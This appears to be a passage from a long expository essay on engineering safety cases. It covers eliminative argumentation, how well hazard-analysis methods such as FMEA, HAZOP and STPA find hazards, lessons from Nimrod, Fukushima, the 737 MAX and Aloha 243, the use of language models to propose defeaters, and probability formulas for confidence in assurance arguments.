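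Before any tests, the engineers might think there is a 60 percent chance that the pump has no fault, a 30 percent chance that it has one of ten listed faults, and a 10 percent chance that it has a fault they haven't listed. Tests then rule out all ten listed faults. If these tests would not have revealed an unlisted fault, the two remaining possibilities are still in the ratio of six to one, so the chance of no fault rises to about 86 percent and the chance of an unlisted fault rises to about 14 percent.

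Eliminating the listed faults therefore makes both remaining possibilities more likely. Only evidence about the unlisted faults can change the ratio between them. For example, if the tests would have revealed half of the unlisted faults, the chance of no fault would be about 92 percent. But the engineers have to guess this proportion, as well as the original 10 percent, unless they have a statistical way to estimate what they missed.

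### Unconceived alternatives

Kyle Stanford's book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) argues that scientists have good reason to worry about the catch-all. Scientists often accept a fundamental theory because it explains the evidence better than any rival they know of. According to Stanford, scientists in the past repeatedly failed to think of theories that the same evidence supported about equally well and that later scientists accepted. Scientists today are probably in the same position.

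One of Stanford's cases is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. Darwin thought that every part of the body gives off tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. Children would then resemble their parents because the parents' bodies produced the material that formed them. Stanford argues that Darwin never considered that parents and children might be alike because both developed from the same inherited material, so this idea was missing from his list of possible explanations.

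Stanford considers elimination reliable when people have good grounds for thinking they know all the plausible alternatives, as when somebody looks for a lost glove in a small apartment. The dispute is about whether scientists have such grounds for their most fundamental theories. Some of the replies to Stanford are more useful to engineers than others.

One reply is that Stanford's examples concern individuals, and that a large scientific community will think of things that Darwin didn't. This applies fairly well to safety arguments, and supports asking nurses as well as engineers about a pump. But the members of a community can all overlook the same thing, especially if they had the same training and use the same methods. Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger reply that when scientists try hard to find an alternative and fail, this is some evidence that few alternatives exist.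 Engineers can make the same argument about hazards, but a failed search is evidence only if it could have found the kind of hazard that is missing.

A third reply is that the successful parts of old theories tend to survive. Augustin Fresnel's equations for the reflection of light, for instance, remained in use after physicists gave up the belief that light travels through an ether. This reply helps an engineer little, because a safety case that overlooks one fatal hazard has a false top claim, even though most of its other claims may be true.

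### What designers can rule out

Unlike scientists, who have to take nature as they find it, engineers can shorten the list of alternatives by changing the system's parts or how they fit together. The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, is a good example. It sends two beams of particles in opposite directions around a 27-kilometer ring. A beam that strays from its path could badly damage the machine, so a protection system has to remove the beams within 400 microseconds of a failure.

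*Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues, 2025) gives the time each stage takes. The monitors around the ring report a problem within 80 microseconds, the system that collects the reports takes up to 120 more, and removing the beams takes at most 178. The total is at most 378 microseconds, just inside the limit. Engineers can be confident that they haven't forgotten a stage, because they built the chain themselves.

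The design also protects against many causes of failure that nobody has to name. The beams may circulate only while a continuous "permit" signal is present. If a damaged cable or anything else interrupts the signal, the system diverts the beams into a large block of graphite, whether or not anyone thought of that cause. The designers have in effect eliminated part of the catch-all, which a physicist comparing theories can't do. But this protection doesn't help if something keeps the signal on when it ought to stop, and the list of things that could do that is still open.

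A complete list of parts also doesn't give a complete list of the ways they can interact. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a system with two redundant units, either of which is enough to keep it safe. A team that lists only the ways each unit could fail would miss the case in which both work, which needs its own argument because the units might interfere with each other. Designers also have much less control over who uses a system and where than over its parts. Stanford's problem is therefore mild for the wiring of a pump and more serious for what happens on a busy hospital ward.

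### The method in practice

One of the largest published eliminative arguments also concerns the collider's protection system. Engineers from Critical Systems Labs, a Canadian consulting firm, wrote it with university researchers, using public documents. In *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large*, Millet, Diemert and colleagues report that the diagram has 509 nodes, of which 105 are defeaters. One defeater is that the graphite block could overheat when it absorbs a beam. The team answers it with figures for how much heat the block can take and a rule that no experiment may start until the block has cooled. Experts from CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, confirmed that ten of the defeaters exposed risks that nothing in the system mitigated.

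The work took about 92 person-days, a small effort for a protection system estimated to cost $200 million. Viger and colleagues report that CERN's experts accepted all the defeaters and could add only a handful. They conclude that the method has high precision (few of the doubts it produces are spurious) and high recall (it misses few real ones).

The result is encouraging, especially the discovery of ten unmitigated risks, but the claim about recall needs care. The researchers could measure only how many of the doubts known to CERN's experts were on the list. A doubt that both the experts and the team missed would not have lowered the figure. Some of the CERN engineers also co-wrote the study, and Critical Systems Labs makes the software the team used. Because the team worked from public documents, a doubt that was new to the team may have been familiar to the designers.

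Simon Diemert and Jeff Joyce of the same firm had described their experience with earlier industrial projects in 2020. According to Viger and colleagues' summary, engineers found the method easy to learn, and it helped them review uncertainties critically. Millet and colleagues cite the same experience as evidence that the doubts a team can't remove are useful when it explains risks to managers, regulators and customers. A manager learns very little from a score of 4|6 but can act on a statement that the keypad trials may have used untypical users.

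Practitioners have since changed the method considerably. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) rates confidence as unknown, low, moderate or high instead of counting doubts, with a written explanation of why a given combination of evidence deserves its rating. It refers to "resolving" doubts because completely eliminating one is often impossible. It also lets engineers support a claim with subclaims, which the original method did not allow.

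Their main example comes from Canadian air traffic control, where each aircraft has an identifying code. If two aircraft in the same airspace have the same code, a controller's screen could show one aircraft's altitude as the other's. The argument is that the system will detect duplicates and people will resolve them in time. Part of the evidence is a set of simulations, but there is a doubt about whether they covered enough situations. An analysis of their coverage would settle the doubt, but it isn't available yet, so confidence in the simulations is low. As a result, the team can't have high confidence that the system detects duplicates promptly, whereas a count of open doubts would only have gone up by one.

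Diemert and colleagues acknowledge that listing doubts only shifts the question from whether the subclaims are sufficient to "Have all doubts been identified?" They would answer with a further argument, for instance that experienced people searched systematically, and would tell stakeholders about the doubt that remains. This is much better than counting completeness as one item among many, because a reviewer can ask who searched and how. Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, still expresses confidence in words, and proposes a language for combining statements such as "I have very high belief that this claim is true" throughout a case.

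The software company BlackBerry QNX argued by elimination when it sought certification for its operating system in 2018, after six earlier safety cases that used other methods. The company says this let people doubt the structure of the argument as well as the evidence, and "certainly appears to ensure that the Assurance Case is more honest". That is the company's own impression, and its earlier cases had also satisfied the auditors.

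Engineers can also use AI to help build the list. Viger, Murphy and colleagues had a generative model propose 171 defeaters for two industrial safety cases, one nuclear and one automotive. The cases' developers confirmed a quarter of these as reasonable doubts or real errors. Finding forty or so useful doubts may well be worth the time spent discarding the rest. But this figure, like the one from CERN, depends on what the developers could recognize as a problem, and it doesn't show how many doubts were still missing.

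### Elimination and positive cases

Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer a positive case, in which engineers argue that the system is safe without depending on the refuted defeaters attached to the case. In an eliminative case, the argument is made up of defeaters. The claim at the top of the diagram is in effect that the system is unsafe, and the engineers try to refute it by refuting every reason for it.

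The two forms differ less in logic than this suggests. The positive case for the electrician's light argued that the bulb, the switch and the wiring were all in order, with a side claim that nothing else mattered. An eliminative case would argue that if the light didn't work, the bulb, the switch or the wiring would be at fault, and that none of them is. Both need the premise that the list is complete, and neither provides evidence for it.

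The difference is in how people behave when they write the case. Diemert and colleagues cite the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The official review found that everyone involved in its safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years, and the case became a paperwork exercise. Engineers who have to begin with reasons why the aircraft might be unsafe are probably less likely to make that assumption, though they could still fill the diagram with doubts they already know how to answer.

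None of these reports describes a test in which separate teams wrote the two kinds of case for the same system, so the advantage of elimination is plausible but unmeasured. A positive case is useful because it explains how the system is supposed to stay safe, which a newcomer may find hard to reconstruct from a hundred refuted objections. A sensible compromise would be to keep the positive argument and ask people who did not write it to argue as strongly as they can that the system is unsafe.

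## What searches for hazards have found and missed

Any safety case requires someone to search for hazards and objections. Engineers have been refining their search methods since at least the 1960s, but researchers have rarely measured how much those methods miss. In several of the studies that did, two teams examining the same system produced quite different lists.

### Four ways of searching

An infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, is enough to show how the main methods differ.

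In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a team goes through a machine part by part, or a procedure step by step, and asks how each item could fail, why, and what would follow. A pump's motor, for example, could stop or run too fast, and its battery could go flat. The team scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for how severe it is, how often it will happen and how hard it is to detect. They multiply the three scores and work on the failures with the highest products. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, object that the scores are only ranks, so multiplying them makes no sense. A frequent nuisance with scores of 3, 8 and 8 gets the same product, 192, as a rare but grave failure with scores of 8, 3 and 8.

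FMEA examines items one at a time, so it tends to miss combinations of failures. It also tends to miss harm that occurs when every part works, as when a nurse sets the usual rate for a drug that the pharmacy supplied at double strength.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team looks for deviations from what the designers intended. Rausand (2005) explains that engineers first developed the method for chemical plants and later extended it to software and complex operations. The team divides the system into sections and combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow or pressure. For the pump's tube, "no flow" might suggest a closed clamp, an empty bag or a kink. The team lists each deviation's causes, consequences and existing safeguards. Because the team works section by section, it can miss problems that affect many sections at once, such as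 a power cut.

A fault tree works backward from a harm. The analyst writes "the patient gets an overdose" at the top and asks what could cause it, joining the causes with "and" or "or". In one branch, a nurse might enter the wrong rate while the alarm for excessive rates is off. If nurses enter the wrong rate in one infusion in 1,000, the alarm is off in one in 100, and the two are independent, both happen in one infusion in 100,000. But if alarms are most often off on the busiest wards, where nurses also make the most mistakes, the true figure is higher. Analysts often overlook shared causes like this, and a fault tree doesn't help with a harm that nobody thought to put at the top.

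Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) largely for accidents in which nothing breaks. The team names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Next it draws a diagram of who or what controls what, including the feedback each controller receives. For each command, the team asks whether harm could follow if the controller doesn't give it, gives it in the wrong circumstances, gives it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. For example, "Start the infusion" is unsafe if the patient has just swallowed the same drug as a tablet. Finally, the team works out what could cause each unsafe command.

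STPA treats broken parts mainly as causes of unsafe commands and gives no probabilities. It also depends heavily on the diagram. In *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, a study of a radiotherapy machine, hospital staff helped four specialists define the losses and hazards, and the specialists then drew the diagram.

Each method makes people ask questions they might otherwise skip. But each starts from some description of the system or the harm, such as a parts list, drawings or a control diagram, and offers little help with whatever that description leaves out.

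### Two teams at one clinic

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two ways of searching for hazards at an anticoagulation service in London, where pharmacists monitor patients who take warfarin to prevent blood clots. Two groups each had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. One group spent six hours on a version of FMEA for healthcare. The other spent two hours on a structured what-if technique, in which facilitators ask what would happen if each step of a procedure went wrong. Both groups had the same facilitators and diagram of the clinic's tasks.

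The what-if group identified 61 risks and the FMEA group identified 72. Only 17 of the what-if group's risks and 16 of the FMEA group's had a full match on the other list, though some others matched in part. The FMEA group gave its highest risk rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to pursue. None of these 12 had a full match on the what-if list, and seven had no match at all.

The researchers used a method called capture-recapture to estimate the total number of risks from the overlap between the two lists, and got 190. If partial matches count as half, the lists together contain about 110 different risks, so about 80 would be on neither.

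Other evidence from the clinic revealed a few of the hazards the groups missed. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, although the staff take blood samples. Neither considered that the electronic record might disagree with the paper record the patient carries. Investigations of earlier incidents had identified communication with family doctors and other services as a key problem, but it hardly appeared on either list. Both groups followed the task diagram, which covered only what the clinic controlled directly. The FMEA group raised the question of whether patients understood their treatment, but "parked" it because it didn't fit the format, and it never reached the final list.

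Afterward, nine of the ten participants said that their workshop had identified the most serious hazards in the care of patients. This counts against the imagination reading of indefeasibility, on which a case passes if its assessors can't imagine an undefeated defeater. The participants knew the clinic, had just spent hours thinking about what could go wrong, and were mostly satisfied. However, nine of the ten also said that they needed more time.

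The study was small, none of the participants had used the methods before, and the FMEA was shorter than experts recommend. The two researchers who compared the lists also agreed only moderately at first about which risks were the same. Experienced teams may do much better. The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, reports that when it had pairs of equivalent expert teams carry out a HAZOP of the same unit at several sites, their findings overlapped by 80 percent. The institute was describing its own trials, but it's plausible that good drawings and long experience raise the overlap. Even with an 80 percent overlap, each team would have findings that the other had missed.

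### Lists checked against incidents

Teams can agree with each other and still all miss the same hazard, so some researchers have compared hazard lists with what actually went wrong.

Shebl and colleagues compared predicted failures with reported incidents for two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin, at two English teaching hospitals. A team at each hospital had carried out a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) on prescribing, giving and monitoring the drugs. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. Three years of incident reports included 22 relevant ones, of which the teams had anticipated 13. Of the other nine, two involved drugs prescribed by the wrong route and seven involved missed doses.

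A missed dose is about the simplest thing that can go wrong with a medicine, and it was the most common incident in the hospitals' own records. Nobody needed a better imagination to find it. The guide word "no" would have prompted it, and so would an hour with the incident database. One senior doctor who later read the list noticed at once that it also lacked checks for allergies. (Shebl and colleagues had invited comments from 56 members of staff, and three replied.)

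In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021) report that their team at a British cancer center identified 36 ways radiotherapy for lung cancer could go wrong. Staff had reported 38 incidents over two years, and 13 were not on the list. Six were delays and three were problems with appointment times. In two others, staff failed to take a scan that was due, and in another nobody told a patient that the aim of the treatment had changed. Only one, a technical fault in preparing a treatment plan, was something the manufacturer considered unpredictable. The team added four entries to the list as a result.

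Industrial plants are probably better documented than hospitals, but hazard searches there have not obviously done better. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 accidents and disturbances from seven Finnish process plants and 18 more from a data bank. They judged that four methods, including HAZOP and FMEA, would have identified 55 percent of the contributing causes overall, with 66 percent of the physical causes, 49 percent of the human ones and 33 percent of those in management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misreadings of the state of the plant were the hardest to identify. The evaluators did not run the methods. They already knew what had happened when they judged what a team would have thought of, which may have made the methods look better than they are.

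These studies also didn't run the cleanest test, which would be to finish an analysis, leave it unchanged and record what goes wrong over the following years. The antibiotic incidents happened before or around the time of the FMEA, and Gilmore and Rowbottom drew their first list partly from old risk assessments.

*Results Matter*, by the engineering consultant R. J. MacGregor, compares HAZOP with a rival method in which an analyst follows the flow through the drawings before the meeting and imagines each component failing in turn. For a heavy-oil facility, the HAZOP team listed 58 distinct causes of trouble and the rival method produced 93. For a natural gas well, the figures were 67 and 119. The heavy-oil HAZOP included no failures that affected the whole site, such as a loss of power. It also listed almost as many causes as the rival method for the first section of the plant (23 against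 24) but only 2 against 10 for the last, and MacGregor suspects that people were tired or running out of time.

MacGregor promotes the rival method, and a longer list of causes isn't necessarily better. The HAZOP teams also found things that the drawings didn't show and only operators and maintenance staff knew. At the gas well, they thought of forest fires and hailstorms. The comparison is better evidence that the two kinds of search complement each other than that one should replace the other.

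Raw counts are hard to interpret. Gilmore and Rowbottom note that published analyses of radiosurgery, which aims narrow beams at a tumor, list from 86 to 409 failure modes, depending partly on how finely the team divides the work. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) collected 62 hazard analyses, including one in which Pawlicki and colleagues applied both FMEA and STPA to radiosurgery. They found 132 failure modes with FMEA. With STPA, they found 83 unsafe commands and 472 ways those commands could arise. These are different kinds of item, so the totals don't show which method found more.

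The evidence is thin. Shebl and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to test whether FMEA results were valid, and much of the later work comes from single hospitals. Still, most of the studies reach similar conclusions, and engineers who review the field agree with them. Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment and say that HAZOP and FMEA do not guarantee completeness. A team that has used one method once, however carefully, has poor grounds for claiming that its list of hazards is complete. It has better grounds if it also uses a second method, a second team and the incident records, because these tend to miss different hazards.

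### Defeaters from language models

A language model can provide an inexpensive second search for objections to a safety case, and several groups have tried this since 2024. One of the first tools was CoDefeater. Its developers gave a model 58 propositions from a safety argument about the Large Hadron Collider and checked whether it could reproduce the objections, called defeaters, that people had already written down. By their count, the model fully identified more than half of them.

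In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA engineers Graydon and Lehman (2025) surveyed 14 works on language models and safety cases, eight of which tried to measure how well the models did. The examples usually came from papers older than the models, so a model may have seen the answers in training. They were also small academic examples that leave out most of what a real aircraft certification requires. Graydon and Lehman concluded that nobody had yet shown that using language models to produce or assess assurance arguments works.

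They also asked what the models should be compared with. If a model has only absorbed common patterns of objection, a printed checklist might serve engineers as well. Many published defeaters, such as a loss of power, are ordinary failures that a safety analysis should already have found. No one knows how well people check a model's suggestions, which is a different task from thinking of objections. Engineers may also put less thought into finding objections if they expect the model to supply them.

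The best figures on false alarms come from Viger (2025), *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*. They cover the 171 machine-generated defeaters mentioned earlier, a quarter of which the cases' developers confirmed. About 52 percent of the 171 gave concrete information about what was wrong, where, and why it mattered, and about 5 percent were irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair. In a separate trial, eight practitioners used the tool while they developed safety cases and adopted about 32 percent of its suggestions. As with the two groups at the clinic, the people and the model each found defeaters that the other missed. About 23 percent came only from the people and about 30 percent only from the model.

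Viger argues that a model's mistakes do little harm here, because a spurious objection creates false doubt rather than false confidence. That is true of any single objection, but a manager who hears that a model raised 171 points about the case, all now closed, may well become more confident than the search justifies.

The hit rates are uncertain because they depend on experts' scores, and the experts often disagreed. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) re-examined the scores that two experts had given the defeaters. For a car's cruise control, the experts agreed on the quality of the stated reason in 42 of 75 cases, or 56 percent. Chance would have produced about 57 percent, given how often each expert awarded each score. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' agreement ranged from −0.02 to 0.44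 across the parts of a defeater and the two safety cases. Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program that scored more consistently, but it learned from defeaters on which the two experts had agreed, so it can only imitate their shared judgment.

Models have had similar results when asked to review a whole safety case. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tested four models and found them useful as assistants, though they sometimes invented problems or made comments too generic to help. The models in these tests are now well out of date, and current ones would very likely do better.

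A hazard analysis can fill in every entry and still miss hazards, and better language models won't necessarily fix this. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes software that uses language models to carry out STPA. In one run, using Claude Opus 4.8, the software analyzed itself. It set up 156 slots for unsafe commands, one for each combination of controller, command and type of error, and attached a hazard and a safety constraint to every slot. This doesn't show that the analysis was complete, because the software was designed to fill every slot and the check could not reveal a controller missing from the model of the system. Claude also didn't mark any slot as inapplicable, which is a little suspicious. When models from five companies analyzed the same three hardware systems, their thoroughness differed by more than a factor of three, so either the least thorough model missed a great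 deal or the most thorough one padded its list.

### Three accidents that somebody had imagined

Studies of hazard lists mostly count small failures. Official inquiries into disasters provide another kind of evidence, because investigators spend months finding out who knew what. In three well-known cases, somebody had thought of the danger beforehand.

In 2006, the Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire soon after refueling in the air and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct in a bay beside the fuselage. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case listed fire in that bay as Hazard H73. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had rated such a fire "improbable" and the risk therefore tolerable. A hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod in 2004, before BAE finished the safety case.

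A careless search did, in a sense, find the danger. The analysts looked in the right place and recorded the right hazard but assessed it wrongly. Haddon-Cave concluded that competent work would have exposed the danger and prevented the loss. BAE had also left about 40 percent of the hazards open and 30 percent unclassified, without making this clear to the Ministry of Defence. The case would therefore have failed even the most lenient reading of indefeasibility, because the assessors could have found defeaters just by reading the hazard log.

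In March 2011, a tsunami 14 or 15 meters high flooded a nuclear power station at Fukushima that its owner, TEPCO, had prepared for waves of about 6 meters. The water cut off the electricity needed to cool the reactors, and three of them melted down. The Japanese parliament's investigation commission reported in 2012 that TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to reach the site could cut off all power. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers had calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 meters. Managers asked an engineering society to study the calculation method further and left the defenses as they were. TEPCO gave the regulator the figure on March 7, 2011, four days before the tsunami.

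The managers had some reason to doubt the calculation. It assumed that a great earthquake could strike anywhere along the offshore trench, even where none had been recorded, and seismologists disagreed about that. But under the rules of Assurance 2.0, even an unproved defeater leaves a claim unsupported, so TEPCO's claim that its plant was safe from tsunamis was unsupported for nearly three years.

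However, knowing about a hazard doesn't guarantee that people can prevent the harm. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the government did not have to compensate evacuees, because a seawall designed around the 2008 calculation would probably not have stopped the actual tsunami, which came from a much larger earthquake. Watertight doors or generators on higher ground might have protected the plant better.

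The third case is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and an automatic function called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake, but judged the effect manageable because it assumed pilots would recognize the problem within seconds and correct it. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail surface, without the many other warnings that a faulty sensor would set off. Indonesian investigators noted that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were wrong, although they were consistent with the industry's guidelines.

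MCAS originally worked only at high speed and could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees, but Boeing later extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time. An international panel of aviation authorities found that nobody had adequately reviewed the earlier assumptions as Boeing expanded the system, and that the American regulator had received only fragmentary information about the changes.

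People inside Boeing had also raised the right objections. According to a committee of the US House of Representatives, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken activation of MCAS in a simulator in 2012, and called the result catastrophic. In 2015 an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. An ordinary FMEA would include the same question. Someone needed to ask it again after the redesign and report the answer to a person who could stop the project.

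Hindsight makes all this look easier than it was. Investigators who know how an accident happened can search the files for a memo that predicted it, but nobody collects the memos that predicted accidents that never happened. Even so, the assessors needed to take more seriously the possibilities they already knew about, and imagining more of them would not have saved any of these systems.

### Confirmation bias and adversarial review

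Leveson thinks safety cases encourage people to dismiss warnings. In a 2011 article on their use in certification, Leveson argued that trying to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias. In traditional safety engineering, people instead try to find out how the system could cause harm. One of Leveson's examples, the Nimrod, fits well because everyone involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Haddon-Cave drew a similar lesson and proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases".

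Supporters of safety cases largely accept that this bias is a problem. Bloomfield and colleagues call it "a valid concern" that human judgment is prone to it, and this is one reason they want people to raise defeaters. Rushby and coauthors, whom Gohar and colleagues quote, say more cautiously that a systematic search for plausible defeaters "may be an effective way" to counteract the bias.

The Ministry of Defence hired the defense company QinetiQ as an independent adviser to check BAE's work on the Nimrod. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had supported BAE's reports without reading them properly, so the safety case had passed an independent review only on paper. At Boeing, the test pilot and the engineer acted as critics, but they had no power to keep an objection open.

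Adversarial review has also succeeded, for example by revealing ten unmitigated risks at the Large Hadron Collider. It seems to have worked there because the reviewers were assigned to produce objections and had time to do so, and because people who could act on the results took part. Many companies probably offer reviewers much less. Gohar and colleagues report that some organizations do a single round of defeater analysis while others repeat it. In their 2026 paper on defeater cards, they warn that poor documentation makes it possible to game an audit.

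Leveson seems right about the bias but too pessimistic about correcting it. Abolishing safety cases would not remove the problem, because hazard analysts can also be biased, for instance toward hazards the company already knows how to handle. But this reply works only if critics really challenge the safety case. An assessor who applies the search reading should ask which objections caused trouble and for an example of a change the team made in response, because a review that led to no changes was probably a formality.

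### The accident that John Downer thinks nobody could have foreseen

Skeptical reviewers can challenge a belief only if they have some reason to doubt it. On April 28, 1988, about 18 feet of the upper fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. The escaping air swept a flight attendant out to her death. The pilots landed the plane with passengers strapped into their seats in the open air.

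Boeing's engineers knew that an aircraft's skin could crack, so they built reinforcing straps into the fuselage to make a growing crack change direction. A flap of skin would then open and let the air out without destroying the aircraft. When they cut into pressurized test sections with blades, the skin behaved as they expected. But the Aloha aircraft had made nearly 90,000 flights, well beyond the 75,000 it was designed for, in warm and salty air. The glue in its joints had failed, and tiny cracks had formed at many rivets in a row. These cracks joined up almost at once, and the straps did not stop them.

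In a 2011 article, the sociologist John Downer calls this an epistemic accident, meaning one caused by an engineering belief that was false but that people had good reasons to hold. He argues that such accidents are unavoidable. A test never reproduces every condition of real use; manufacturers can't, for example, fly an aircraft for twenty years before selling the first one. Engineers therefore have to decide which differences matter, using the same theories that the test is supposed to check. Downer expects epistemic accidents to be more common in novel designs, where there is less experience to expose false beliefs, and thinks each one teaches engineers something they could hardly have learned otherwise.

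If Downer is right, no amount of diligence can make a safety case indefeasible on the strict reading. The engineers' argument had an undefeated defeater even though every test they thought to run supported it.

The accident looks more ordinary in the official inquiry. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the airline's maintenance for failing to find the damage. Boeing had known for years that the early 737s had weak glued joints, and in 1987 it had told airlines to inspect all of those joints for cracks. The American regulator made only part of that inspection compulsory. Downer answers that the aircraft was supposed to survive undetected cracks, so poor maintenance alone should not have caused it to lose its roof. This is a fair point and explains why the engineers were surprised, but it does not settle whether they still had good reason to be surprised.

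The argument about the 737's straps was probably no longer good enough by 1988. In 1978, American certification rules had begun to require designers to allow for fatigue damage at several sites at once, wherever a design made that likely. The rule did not apply to the 737 because the aircraft had won its certificate in 1967. A diligent reviewer in 1967 would most likely have accepted the argument, but one in 1988, with the new rule, the reports of failing glue and a count of the aircraft's flights, should have asked whether tests on new metal were still relevant. On the search reading, then, an argument can be good enough when engineers first make it and no longer good enough twenty years later, even if nobody has changed it.

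## Estimating the chance that something was missed

A reviewer who accepted the argument about the 737's straps in 1967 would have had good reasons and still been wrong. Anyone who judges a safety case can make this kind of mistake, so it matters how sure they are of their verdict. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, accept that indefeasible assurance "does not amount to certainty" and treat confidence as a subjective probability, a number for how strongly a person or group believes a claim. An assessor can therefore judge a case to be indefeasible and be only 95 percent confident in that judgment.

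This gives the strict reading of the standard a practical use. Nobody can check that no undefeated defeater exists, but people can have some degree of confidence that none does. A search that satisfies the search reading should make them more confident.

### From confidence to safe flights

Rushby uses a short formula to connect the probability that a safety case is right with how often an aircraft will crash. The formula depends on a broad definition of "fault". A system has a fault if its requirements don't match what people need from it, if the engineers' assumptions about the world are false, or if the design or program departs from the requirements. An overlooked hazard usually involves one of the first two kinds of fault. The formula counts only faults that could cause a critical failure, so by definition a fault-free system never has a critical failure.

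Let q be the probability that the system is fault-free, and let f be the probability that a faulty system fails on any one use, such as a flight. The system can get through n uses without a failure in two ways:

- It is fault-free, which has probability q. It then survives any number of uses.
- It is faulty, which has probability 1 − q, but the fault never causes a failure. It survives one use with probability 1 − f, and n independent uses with probability (1 − f)^n.

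Adding the two gives the survival formula:

p(no failure in n uses) = q + (1 − q)(1 − f)^n

Rushby estimates that all the aircraft of one type might make 10^8 to 10^9 flights over their operational life. Suppose q is 0.9 and n is 10^8. If a faulty aircraft fails once in a billion flights, the chance that the type never has a critical failure is about 99 percent. If it fails once in 100 million flights, the chance is about 94 percent, and if it fails once in 10 million, the chance is almost exactly 90 percent. The chance never falls below q, however large f is.

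Testing alone can't provide a floor like this. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if all we know about a system is that it has run for some number of hours without failing, the chance that it will run for as many hours again is only about 50 percent. Justifying a failure rate of one in a billion hours this way would require running a single copy of the system for about 115,000 years without failure.

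American rules require that no catastrophic failure be anticipated during the whole life of an aircraft type, and Rushby suggests that a q of 0.9 might be enough to meet this requirement. But regulators approve many types, and if ten each have a q of 0.9, they should expect one to be faulty. (If the ten are independent, the chance of at least one faulty type is 65 percent.) The floor doesn't protect the people who fly on a faulty type. If that type has a critical failure once in ten million flights, it will have about ten in 100 million.

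The engineers therefore also need evidence that a faulty system would rarely fail. On a single use, the probability of failure is f(1 − q), so a better safety case can make up for less testing. According to Rushby, early nuclear regulators seem to have assumed that protection systems were faulty, and required tests to show that f was below one in a thousand. If they had accepted a q of 0.9, tests showing that f was below one in a hundred would have put the same limit on the probability of failure. Aircraft regulators seem to assume instead that a faulty system is bound to fail. To meet the often-quoted target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, q would then have to be at least 0.999999999, which Rushby calls "completely implausible".

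### What failure-free experience adds

Every use without a failure is some evidence that the system is fault-free, or at least that f is small. If the system has survived r uses, the chance that it will survive the next m is the chance of surviving all r + m divided by the chance of surviving the first r:

[q + (1 − q)(1 − f)^(r+m)] / [q + (1 − q)(1 − f)^r]

Nobody knows f, and experts have little experience on which to base a guess. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) avoids guessing by using the value that gives the most pessimistic prediction. The system would never fail if f were zero, and it would almost certainly have failed already if f were close to one, so the worst value is in between, where failures are rare enough not to have happened yet but common enough to happen soon. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that any other belief about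 f, including one that spreads the probability over many values, gives a prediction at least as optimistic. Engineers call this approach conservative Bayesian inference.

Suppose that q is 0.9 and the system has survived 1,000 uses. For the next 1,000 uses, the worst value of f is about one in 1,400, and even then the chance of no failure is 97 percent. If q were 0.5, the worst-case chance would be 83 percent. The guaranteed chance falls back toward q as the prediction covers more future uses.

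Rushby summarizes the result as a rule of thumb. If q is above 0.9, the chance of completing n uses is "well above" q, provided the system has already completed more than n/10 of them. "Well above" slightly overstates the result, because when q is 0.9 and the system has completed exactly a tenth of the uses, the formula gives about 93 percent for the rest.

Even so, the rule would require at least ten million failure-free flights before it could be applied to a total of 100 million, and flight tests might provide only a thousand. Rushby therefore extends the claim in stages. At first, regulators need confidence only in the first six months of service, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a critical failure, their flights count as evidence for the next six months, when the fleet is larger, and so on. If each stage multiplies the total number of flights by ten, five stages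 take it from a thousand to 100 million.

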